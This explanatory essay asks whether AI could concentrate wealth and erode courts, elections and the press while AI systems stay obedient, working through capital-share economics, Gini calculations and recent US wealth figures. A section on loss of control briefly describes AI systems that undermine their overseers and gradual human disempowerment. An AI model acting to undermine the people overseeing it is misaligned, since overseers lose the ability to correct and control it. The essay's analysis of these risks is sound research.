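# Whether AI-driven wealth concentration could erode social institutions without a catastrophic loss of control

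## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI-driven wealth concentration occurs when artificial intelligence increases the share of a society's assets held by a small group of people. Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers consider it a more likely danger than human extinction. They expect the owners of AI to grow so rich that laws, elections and customs no longer constrain them, while the AI systems still do what their owners ask. Others accept much of this account but deny that the danger is separate from the catastrophes that AI safety researchers already study.

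In an imaginary country of fifty million people, some decades from now, AI systems run the factories, farms and offices. They do the work their owners set them and have never disobeyed anyone. Goods are cheap. A monthly payment and free services from the companies that own the machines let a typical household eat better and live longer than its grandparents did. Three hundred families hold nearly all the shares in those companies and nearly all the land and housing. Elections still take place every four years, but the families pay for the campaigns, employ the lawyers who draft the bills and own the news outlets that report on both. No law they opposed has passed in twenty years.

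Parts of this already exist. In the 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in suits over AI, cites Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Hereditary monarchs rule these countries, taxes are low, and oil and gas pay for housing, health care, schooling and public jobs. The comparison supports the modest point that people can live well in a state that gives them no say. It provides little evidence about whether a democracy would become such a state, since none of the four was ever a democracy. Butterick also cites Venezuela after 1998, which did lose its democracy but ended in economic crisis, so it doesn't match the invented country either.

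The claim that AI is likelier to lead here than to human extinction, and that this should set priorities, has five premises:

1. AI concentrates wealth.
2. Concentrated wealth weakens institutions.
3. Neither step needs a loss of control over AI systems.
4. This outcome is more probable than human extinction.
5. Governments and researchers should therefore treat it as a separate problem, and as a prior one.

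A person can accept that AI will enrich its owners and still expect courts and voters to keep them in check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that each link in a chain of this sort needs its own argument, and that evidence for one does not automatically support the rest. The outcome requires the first three premises to hold together, which lowers its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 70 per cent chance that AI concentrates wealth to this degree, a 50 per cent chance that institutions then give way, and a 60 per cent chance that humans keep control of the machines throughout. The probability of the whole outcome is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21 per cent.

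Inferring that a risk is "prior" to extinction because it is "more probable" requires a further assumption. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) rates the seriousness of a risk by how many people it affects, how badly it affects them, and how probable it is. Comparing a risk with extinction on probability alone doesn't settle how many people each would affect or how badly.

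### Wealth, income and power

Wealth is a stock, while income is a flow. CORE Econ's *A world of differences*, a chapter of an economics textbook, defines wealth as assets minus debts, so savings are wealth, while the interest on them is income. A family with a $400,000 house and a $300,000 mortgage has $100,000 of wealth in the house, regardless of its income. The OECD's *Framework for Statistics on the Distribution of Household Income, Consumption and Wealth* describes income as the flow that lets people consume and that adds to their wealth or draws it down.

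A country's income comes partly from work (the labour share) and partly from owning assets (the capital share). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, warns that AI may shift earnings from labour to owners of capital, such as shareholders. This shift in income would turn into wealth concentration if the owners reinvested what they did not spend, or if share prices rose because investors expected the profits.

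The Gini coefficient, which CORE Econ's *The rules of the game* traces to the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, sums up in one number how unevenly people share income or wealth. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Five people are enough to show how it works (figures in thousands of dollars):

| Person | Yearly income | Wealth | Running share of all wealth |
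|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Ben | 15 | 5 | 5% |
| Chloe | 20 | 10 | 15% |
| Dev | 25 | 15 | 30% |
| Eva | 30 | 70 | 100% |

The Gini coefficient can be worked out from a graph drawn in a square with sides of length 1. The share of people runs along the bottom (20 per cent, 40 per cent and so on), and the values in the last column run up the side. If all five people owned the same amount, the points would lie on the diagonal, but here they fall below it. A is the area between the diagonal and the line through the points, and B is the area under that line. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient?* gives the formula as A / (A + B). The area under the diagonal, A + B, is 0.5. B can be divided into five strips, each 0.2 wide, with average heights of 0, 0.025, 0.1, 0.225 and 0.65. These heights add up to 1, so B is 0.2, A is 0.3, and the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.3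 / 0.5 = 0.6. The same steps give 0.2 for income, so these five people have fairly equal incomes but very unequal wealth. In real economies too, ownership is already much more concentrated than income, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

The coefficient has some blind spots. If everyone's wealth grows tenfold it stays at 0.6, so a whole country can become rich without moving it. Very different distributions can also produce the same value. If Ana, Ben and Chloe own nothing while Dev and Eva own 50 each, the result is again 0.6, although the largest owner now has half of everything instead of 70 per cent and faces a rival of equal size. When the question is who can dictate the law, that difference may matter more than the coefficient, which is a reason to look at the share of the richest 1 per cent, or the richest few hundred people, as well. (In a group this small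 the coefficient cannot even reach 1: if Eva owned everything it would be 0.8. The ceiling approaches 1 as the population grows.)

Power is the ability to make decisions for other people and make sure those decisions hold. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case as a few people making all of the important decisions about the future. Power is different from wealth, since a judge on a modest salary can have a good deal of power and a rich merchant under an absolute king could have very little. The economist Douglass North notes in *Institutions* (1991) that rulers who were free to seize private assets seldom held back for long, because repeated wars emptied their treasuries.

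Because wealth and power don't always go together, the premise that wealth weakens institutions is a causal claim, which a list of large fortunes cannot prove. Some of the literature does not separate the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so we can't tell from a high rating whether an expert is worried about owners' wealth or their power.

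### Institutions and their erosion

North defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". They can be formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, or informal, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. A statute that bars judges from hearing cases about companies they own shares in is formal, while the expectation that a newspaper's owner will not dictate its election coverage is usually informal, and few courts would enforce it. North counts enforcement as part of the institution, and compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. In the debate about AI, the word has a looser meaning and covers any lasting set of rules, roles and shared expectations that governs conduct, including courts, elections and a free press.

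Enforcement can weaken without any change to the rule. In North's account, an effective institution makes cooperation more rewarding or cheating less rewarding. Suppose the law sets a fine of $10 million for bribing an official, and prosecutors catch one briber in two. A bribe then costs $5 million in fines on average. If the government cuts the prosecutors' budget until they catch one in a hundred, the average cost drops to $100,000, though the law is the same. A growing fortune can also weaken the deterrent, even without a budget cut. The fine would take most of a $12 million fortune, but only 0.005% of a $200 billion one.

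Institutional erosion is the gradual loss of this power to constrain the strong, even where the institutions formally survive. Butterick describes one result, which political scientists call illiberal democracy. Several parties still contest elections and the constitution still separates powers, but in practice one party rules and individual rights shrink.

Reform also changes the rules, but powerful people must still obey them, and the new rules sometimes restrain them more. North's example is England, where the Glorious Revolution of 1688 placed Parliament above the crown and so ended arbitrary royal seizures of property. The Revolution was hardly an orderly amendment, which suggests that reform depends more on whom the new rules restrain than on how they came about. In a collapse, institutions lose their form and function together, and everyone notices because the courts close, officials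 stop turning up, and people look to armed groups for protection.

Erosion is harder to detect than collapse and easy to confuse with reform. When an elected legislature abolishes an inheritance tax, the voters may have wanted it, or wealthy heirs may have used their money to control the legislature. The text of the act won't show which happened, so a better test would be whether voters could restore the tax if they changed their minds.

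The claim also assumes that institutions have constrained economic power, since a constraint that never worked cannot erode. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that regular, free and fair elections have always been compatible with great inequalities of wealth and influence, and that a democratic state is working normally when it fails to hold economic power to account. If that is right, AI would have less to destroy than the claim supposes, but there would also be less to stop it.

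### Loss of control and existential catastrophe

Loss of control has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared official and scholarly definitions and found that they differ even on whether control can be regained. A bill before the US Senate would include cases where a system merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

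The claim about wealth depends on a strict definition of loss of control like the second, in which AI systems act against the wishes of every human meant to direct them and nobody can correct them. The invented country has not lost control in this sense, because three hundred families get exactly what they ask for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. By this definition most citizens of the invented country have already lost control and the third premise is false, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the premise.

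One case is harder to classify because it falls between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also accepts that control could be lost gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Researchers call the resulting loss of human influence gradual disempowerment. If the three hundred families end up approving whatever their systems recommend because they can no longer judge the advice, the country has drifted into passive loss of control.

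Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently destroys most of its potential. He distinguishes four classes, in which humanity goes extinct, never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a form that is dismal and cannot be repaired, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), gives examples that leave survivors, including a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns and an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world. Permanence is hard to establish at the time, and Greaves notes that someone writing shortly after such a takeover could not be certain that it would last.

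The invented country does not qualify as an existential catastrophe, because it is one country among many and its people may still regain a say in how it is run. A worldwide and permanent version is harder to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent human disempowerment alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and allow that people might be prosperous under it, whereas the regime in Greaves's example keeps most people in very poor conditions. Whether lasting rule by a few owners belongs in the category remains disputed. The answer affects what the fourth premise can establish. That premise compares the outcome only with extinction, and if permanent rule by a few is itself a kind of existential catastrophe, it cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole.

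### Who presses the claim and who resists it

Butterick gives the fullest statement of the claim. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made an early, related argument in May 2023 in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply to a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames capitalism for it. Hinton has also warned of extinction, so his remark supports the first premise but not the fourth. Two groups resist the claim. Economists who expect AI to have only modest effects have reason to doubt that it will concentrate wealth on this scale. Others think the danger is grave and therefore refuse to separate it from the other major risks of AI. 80,000 Hours ranks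 extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, close to a takeover by AI systems, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats it as one of the large risks of very rapid AI progress.

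## How AI could concentrate wealth

Wages have usually risen as societies accumulated machines, tools and buildings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain this using the example of hammers and hands. A third hammer adds little when a person has only two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each additional one earns its owner less, while hands become scarcer relative to hammers and wages rise.

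The essay, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, appeared in December 2025 and revisits an argument by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty wrote in 2013 that wealth concentrates without limit unless governments redistribute it, or wars or spendthrift heirs break it up. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, but will be right about a future in which machines can run without them. The people who were richest at the start, or their heirs, would then end up owning nearly everything unless governments taxed capital heavily. Some steps in this argument are stronger than others.

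### What decides the capital share

Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function:

Y = A × [a × K^((s−1)/s) + (1−a) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is overall productivity, and a is the weight on capital, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how strongly firms change their mix of machines and workers when relative prices change. The economist Brian Albrecht gives an example in a reply to the essay, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026): if wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, they are very responsive. In this case, s is about 2.

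In a competitive market, a unit of capital or labour earns what the last unit adds to output, which is the derivative of Y. The two derivatives are:

return on capital = a × Z × K^(−1/s)

wage = (1−a) × Z × L^(−1/s)

Z is a long expression, but it is the same in both lines. Multiplying the first line by K gives all income from capital, and multiplying the second by L gives all income from labour. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

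capital income / labour income = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((s−1)/s)

If s is below 1 (capital and labour are gross complements), the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker reduces the capital share. If s is above 1 (they are gross substitutes), the exponent is positive, so more capital per worker raises it. If s is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the function takes a simpler form, called Cobb-Douglas, in which the shares stay at a and 1−a however much capital there is, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains.

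Suppose 40 per cent of an economy's income goes to owners of capital and 60 per cent to workers, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. The ratio of capital to labour income starts at 40/60, or 0.67. If s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 2, the exponent (s − 1)/s is 0.5, so the ratio grows by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.16, to 2.11. Owners then get 2.11/3.11, or 68 per cent, of income.

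| s | Capital share | Output | Wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 156 | 146 | 10 |
| 1 | 40% | 251 | 151 | 100 |
| 2 | 68% | 348 | 112 | 236 |

Suppose the owners of capital come to have ten times as much of it. If s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 2, their income grows almost sixfold. If s is 0.5, their income falls to a quarter of what it was. Trammell and Patel compare the owners in this second case to owners of oases who keep digging new ones until water is so plentiful that nobody pays for it.

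Wages rise in every row, so a falling labour share doesn't by itself make workers poorer. They can become poorer if AI takes over tasks (raising a) faster than capital accumulates. In this example, raising a from 0.4 to 0.7 with no new capital would cut wages from 60 to 30. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, concludes that full automation of production would lower the labour share but could raise or lower wages.

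Piketty's account of the past requires s to be above 1, but most of the evidence suggests it is not. Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that these estimates concern traditional capital, not AI. A printing press needs a printer, but a system that runs the press, repairs it and takes the orders might not need one. We cannot infer from historical estimates what s would be in an economy full of such systems.

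### How far the share could rise

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push s above 1, but disputes that capital's share of income would then rise to 100 per cent. A rise from 40 to 70 per cent requires much weaker assumptions. For the labour share to vanish, capital has to keep growing forever, and investors will only keep adding to it while the return covers both their impatience and depreciation. He puts impatience at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Depreciation could be 30 per cent for the most advanced AI hardware, because next year's model makes this year's obsolete.

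In the example above, suppose that s is 2 and that capital initially receives 40 per cent of output and is worth three years of output. It then returns 13.3 per cent a year before depreciation. As capital per worker grows, the return falls, but never below 5.3 per cent. With depreciation of 5 per cent and impatience of 3 per cent, investors stop adding capital when the return reaches 8 per cent. By then, capital per worker is nine times its starting level and the capital share is 67 per cent. Accumulation would continue forever only if AI also raised productivity by more than half, which would lift the floor from 5.3 per cent to above 8. With depreciation of 30 per cent, productivity would have to rise more than sixfold.

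Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate of 30 per cent for the depreciation of graphics processors, against an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 per cent for capital in general. They use the estimate to argue that owners could quickly move their capital abroad, but don't apply it to whether the capital would accumulate. Still, a sixfold gain is not absurd in their scenario, since a robot that can build a copy of itself in a year returns 100 per cent. The two sides disagree about how productive such machines would be after accounting for obsolescence, and neither has evidence.

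Albrecht also mentions a more direct route to a zero labour share, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes and labour becomes worthless however much capital there is. This doesn't follow from the formula. When s is infinite, the exponent is 1, and a tenfold rise in capital raises the capital share from 40 to 87 per cent. Capital would still have to grow without limit for the labour share to approach zero.

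Whether the capital share reaches 70 or 100 per cent matters less for institutions than it does for Trammell and Patel's argument, because halving the labour share would already transfer an enormous amount of income to owners. Albrecht's objection also concerns only the capital share, which he uses as a stand-in for inequality, so it leaves open who the owners are.

A more basic objection is that s may not rise above 1 while some tasks still need people. In a growth model by Jones and Tonetti, a machine can replace a worker perfectly within any one task, but the tasks are complements, with an elasticity between them well below 1. The least productive tasks, or "weak links", therefore limit output. If machines did nine tasks out of ten at almost no cost, their output would be so plentiful that nobody would pay much for more of it, and most income would go to the people who did the tenth. Trammell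 and Patel accept this, and write that the labour share could even rise as long as labour remains a bottleneck for something important. Their argument applies only once the last bottleneck has gone, and before then there may be a long period in which AI raises wages.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that workers' savings fund some automation, so very rapid automation could destroy part of its own funding. They use "breakaway" for the point at which income from machines and AI is enough to finance further automation. In a simplified example with invented figures, continued automation needs investment worth 20 per cent of output. Owners who save 40 per cent of their income can fund this alone once they receive half of all income, but owners who save 25 per cent must receive 80 per cent. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a shift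 of income towards owners can bring breakaway closer even when further automation lowers total output. After breakaway, owners would need less labour from workers and would no longer need their savings.

### Whether customers will still want people

Full automation means that machines can do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Customers may still not regard the results as equivalent. For example, some prefer a human singer even if a robot hits the same notes.

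The technology analyst Ben Thompson bases a reply on this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. In 1810, 81 per cent of the US population worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1 per cent did, because people kept inventing new and better-paid work. Thompson expects that to continue, since people want art, company and love from other people. He also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material wishes are met, and doubts that today's property law would survive in such a world. His point about ownership is somewhat persuasive if the only worry is poverty, but less so if the worry is power, as in the invented country of the three hundred families.

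Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, makes the case more precisely in *What will be scarce?* He uses the term "relational sector" for work in which human involvement is part of the product, including nursing, teaching and therapy as well as performing. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their budget on this sector. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, explain over 75 per cent of the historical movement between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent if a human had made it, but by only 21 per cent if AI had.

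*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, Forethought, 2026) illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so the example does not assume a strong preference for human services. If L stays at 1, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10. This happens because more machine-made goods soon add almost nothing to satisfaction, so the price that people will pay for them collapses.

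Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because new goods can be added to K. In a June 2026 discussion with Imas, hosted by Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that automation would give people all the horses, yurts and yogurt they could want, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of the economy. Human services also take up the customer's time. People can't spend an hour at a concert and also spend it on whatever entertainment AI comes to offer, so at some point they might decline the concert even if it were free.

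Both sides can cite current figures. Forethought puts total wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation at under 0.6 per cent of US GDP, while Imas counts nearly 50 million US jobs in the broader relational categories. Much therefore depends on whether patients will insist on a human nurse as audiences insist on a human singer, and Imas says economists have no data on this. He accepts that the labour share may shrink and argues only that it will remain substantial, which is compatible with a large shift of income to owners.

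### Who owns the capital

A high capital share would concentrate income only if some people owned more capital than others. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

They expect it to go higher, because rich and poor households own different kinds of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and an ordinary house doesn't help build or run robots. Company shares are more useful to own, and the richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of publicly traded shares. The next 9 per cent hold 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent hold 6 per cent, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. The method used earlier for the five people gives a coefficient of 0.90 for these shareholdings,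 and the true figure must be higher because shareholdings within the top 1 per cent are also very unequal.

If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, and no fortune suffered a shock, inequality would settle at some high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns on their savings. Piketty showed this difference in returns with university endowments, where the largest funds could hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets.

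Small differences in growth rates compound. Suppose one group owns 70 per cent of all wealth, and its wealth grows at 8 per cent a year while everyone else's grows at 5 per cent. After 50 years, the first group's wealth has grown by a factor of 46.9 and the rest's by 11.5. The first group then owns about 90 per cent of all wealth (0.7 × 46.9 / (0.7 × 46.9 + 0.3 × 11.5)). Growth rates can differ this much even if everyone earns the same return. If all income comes from capital and everyone earns 10 per cent a year, the wealth of people who save four fifths of their income grows at 8 per cent, and the wealth of people who save half grows at 5 per cent.

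Wealth becomes more concentrated even though the other group is more than eleven times richer than before. The result is also sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If the first group's wealth grew at 6 per cent, it would own 79 per cent after 50 years. In the past, heavy saving by the rich would have lowered returns and raised wages, which tended to close the gap. The argument that this correction will fail depends on the claims made above about s.

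In the June 2026 discussion, Imas questioned whether the rich would go on saving, arguing that most people accumulate money to spend it or to win admiration, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell replied that a few exceptions are enough to concentrate wealth. If one person keeps accumulating after everyone else stops, that person ends up with most of the wealth, and the capital share of the whole economy comes to reflect what that person buys. If that person wants more robots rather than more concerts, the case for lasting demand for human work is also weaker.

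Small investors may also be unable to buy into the best investments. Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. They attribute the change to the growing importance of assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which lose value if the firm describes them in public. In a very unequal economy, firms would have even less reason to go public, since ordinary savers would have little to invest.

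This step looks weaker than the others, and Trammell has since played it down. In the June 2026 discussion he noted that private firms account for well under 20 per cent of the total market value of US companies, excluding the smallest. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and AI to reduce the cost of the disclosures that listing requires. If he is right, small investors will be able to buy into most of the growth, though only in proportion to what they can save.

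### Poorer countries and later generations

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers and little equipment, so imported machines raised their output greatly. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this catching up, because a robot factory gains nothing from being near people who need work. Each country's income would then stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but such resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of them.

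Imas sees a possible way out for poor countries if AI companies continue to release models that anyone can run. These countries could then adopt AI as cheaply as rich ones, much as Nigerians took up mobile banking sooner than Germans did. In the same discussion, Trammell advised such countries to buy shares in the companies that stand to gain, perhaps through a state fund. Countries without savings can't buy many shares. Their citizens would live with machines owned mostly by foreigners, and their courts and voters might have little power over those owners.

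Today, young people without an inheritance can build wealth by saving part of their wages. If wages become a negligible part of income, Trammell and Patel expect inheritance to determine almost entirely how wealthy people are, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. The rich would therefore have good reason to limit how fast their heirs can spend, using trusts that pay out slowly. Charitable foundations could also outgrow the rest of the economy. US law makes them spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

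Fortunes have seldom lasted, because heirs squander them, founders give them away, and new firms overtake old ones. Permanent dynasties would therefore require something beyond full automation, such as much longer lives or legal instruments that bind descendants more tightly than trusts do now. A high share of income going to capital would not by itself bring about either change.

### Concentration without full automation

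Wealth can also concentrate while most people still have jobs. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains this through the way people save. In textbook models, including Albrecht's benchmark, savers supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed long-run return, so automation cannot permanently raise that return. In the *Uneven Growth* model, savers supply more capital only if the return rises. Automation increases the demand for capital, which permanently raises the return and makes existing fortunes grow faster.

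Their explanation of why this makes the top richer uses only two numbers. Suppose that a fortune grows at a rate g until a misfortune wipes it out, which has a probability p each year. A fraction e^(−pt) of fortunes survive for t years, and each of those has grown by a factor of e^(gt). The fraction of fortunes that exceed x times their original size is therefore x^(−p/g), so the larger g/p is, the more very large fortunes there are. In the simplest version of the model, g/p equals the capital share after depreciation. When automation raises that share, the top gets richer, even if nobody saves at an unusual rate or has access to special investments.

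Moll and colleagues applied a fuller version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2014. They assumed that automation caused the whole rise in the capital share of non-financial companies, from 34.5 to 42.8 per cent. In the model, wages fall by 10 per cent for workers a quarter of the way up the wage scale, while incomes rise by 55 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent. Their index of inequality at the top rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which means that the richest tenth of the top 1 per cent receives about 45 per cent of that group's income, up from about 35 per cent. The rise in the index is 70 to 75 per cent of the actual increase.

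The weak point in Moll and colleagues' result is the assumption that automation caused the rise in the capital share. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which builds on the same mechanism, cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that housing and markups, rather than productive capital, account for much of the measured rise. Housing is less of a problem here because the figures cover only companies, but markups could well explain part of the change. Moll and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that markups would have a similar effect at the top of the distribution. Their result is therefore better evidence of how a higher capital share affects large fortunes than of how much automation contributed to the rise. It also compares two long-run states and does not establish how quickly an economy moves from one to the other.

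A firm with little competition can charge a markup over its costs, which reduces the share of its revenue that goes to workers. Suppose wages are 60 per cent of a firm's costs. If the firm sells at cost, wages are also 60 per cent of its revenue. If it sells at 25 per cent above cost, they are only 48 per cent, so labour's share falls by a fifth even with no new automation. An AI company that no competitor could match might charge such a markup to every business that depended on it.

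In the June 2026 discussion, Imas asked whether AI will resemble electricity or social media. Everyone buys electricity, but most of the gains went to the people and firms that used it, whereas social media platforms kept much of the gain from their services. Imas considered it possible that freely available models will stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, in which case no company could charge high prices for long. Railways provide some historical support for this. Trammell and Patel note that the profits from railways went mostly to people who traded the goods they carried, not to the railways' owners. Even so, the gains from AI could go to the shareholders of the businesses that use it, and the richest tenth of US households own 93 per cent of public shares.

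## What the figures show so far and what forecasters expect

If AI is already enriching shareholders, the richest households' share of US wealth should be growing. Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) reports that the richest 1 per cent held 32.5 per cent of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. The richest tenth held 68.9 per cent.

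| Households | Share of wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 15.0% | $204 million |
| Rest of the richest 1% | 17.5% | $26 million |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | $5.5 million |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | $1 million |
| Poorest half | 2.3% | $60,000 |

(The averages come from dividing about $186 trillion among some 137 million households.)

The top 1 per cent held only 22.5 per cent of wealth in 1990, according to CT Mirror (2026), so much of the rise came before the AI boom. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), the rise paused in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then resumed mainly because of three good years on the stock market.

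### How much of the rise comes from AI companies

Official figures don't show how much of the recent growth in top wealth came from AI, but they do set some limits. *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) reports that the richest 0.1 per cent have gained $14.5 trillion since the end of 2019, about $10 trillion of it from shares and mutual funds. It also puts the group's gain since 2022 at roughly 50 per cent. This implies that the group had about $19 trillion in 2022, and that more than a third of the $14.5 trillion came before ChatGPT set off the boom in AI shares. AI companies can account for some of the remaining $9 trillion or so.

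The Fed's figures can't narrow this down because the Fed assumes that every wealth group holds the same mix of shares, as Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out in Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026). The figures would treat a founder with a billion dollars in one AI company and a retiree with an index fund as owning the same shares in different amounts. Zwick does attribute much of the market's rise to technology companies.

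It is also unclear what counts as an AI company. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire when SpaceX began trading in June 2026, and Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) calls SpaceX a "rocket and artificial intelligence company". A trillion dollars is about half a per cent of all US household wealth, but how much of Musk's fortune reflects the value investors place on SpaceX's AI rather than its rockets is a matter of opinion.

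### Higher prices and lasting ownership

Suppose one person owns $100,000 of stock and another owns a $100,000 house. If the stock doubles in price, the first person's portion of their combined wealth rises from half to two thirds, although neither has bought or sold anything. If the price falls back, so does that portion. In a lasting shift in ownership, the first person would also end up with the house, or with stock that kept paying larger profits.

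Much of the recent rise in the top's share of wealth seems to come from rising stock prices. The richest 0.1 per cent hold $16.2 trillion in stocks and funds, and the top 1 per cent as a whole hold $32.9 trillion, about 51 per cent of the total. If stock prices fell by 30 per cent and nothing else changed, the top 0.1 per cent's share of all wealth would drop from 15 to 13.9 per cent, and the top 1 per cent's from 32.5 to 30.4 per cent. Both would then be slightly below their levels at the end of 2024, 14.0 per cent (Federal Reserve, *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*) and 31.0 per cent (Federal Reserve, *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*).

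The top 0.1 per cent gained $2.7 trillion between the first and last quarters of 2025, $2.4 trillion of it from shares and funds. In the next quarter its shares lost about $350 billion in value, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, and its total wealth slipped too. An earlier reversal was larger. Osmonbekov reports that the average household in the top 0.1 per cent was 6.5 times as rich as one in the rest of the top 1 per cent in early 1998, but only about 5 times as rich in early 2003, after the dot-com crash. The ratio is now 7.7, a record, and Zwick suspects that it reflects "very specific economic shocks" more than a deep change in the economy.

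The Fed's method makes a lasting shift hard to detect. The Fed surveys households every three years and forecasts each group's holdings for the quarters after the latest survey, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The most detailed data behind the figures date from 2022. If the rich have since bought a larger share of the country's companies, the quarterly figures may not show it until data from a new survey are added.

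The top 1 per cent's share of wealth is still ten percentage points higher than in 1990, despite the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. The poorest half fared worse in 2008 because their wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes. Their share fell below 1 per cent and has since partly recovered. Ensign and Lahart note that this group's wealth has grown faster in percentage terms since 2019 than any other's, because of rising house prices and pandemic aid, though it started from very little.

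### The labour share

High share prices partly reflect expected future profits, so they will last only if those profits arrive. The labour share gives some idea of whether income is moving towards owners. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9 per cent in early 2000, and the series goes back to 1947, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*.

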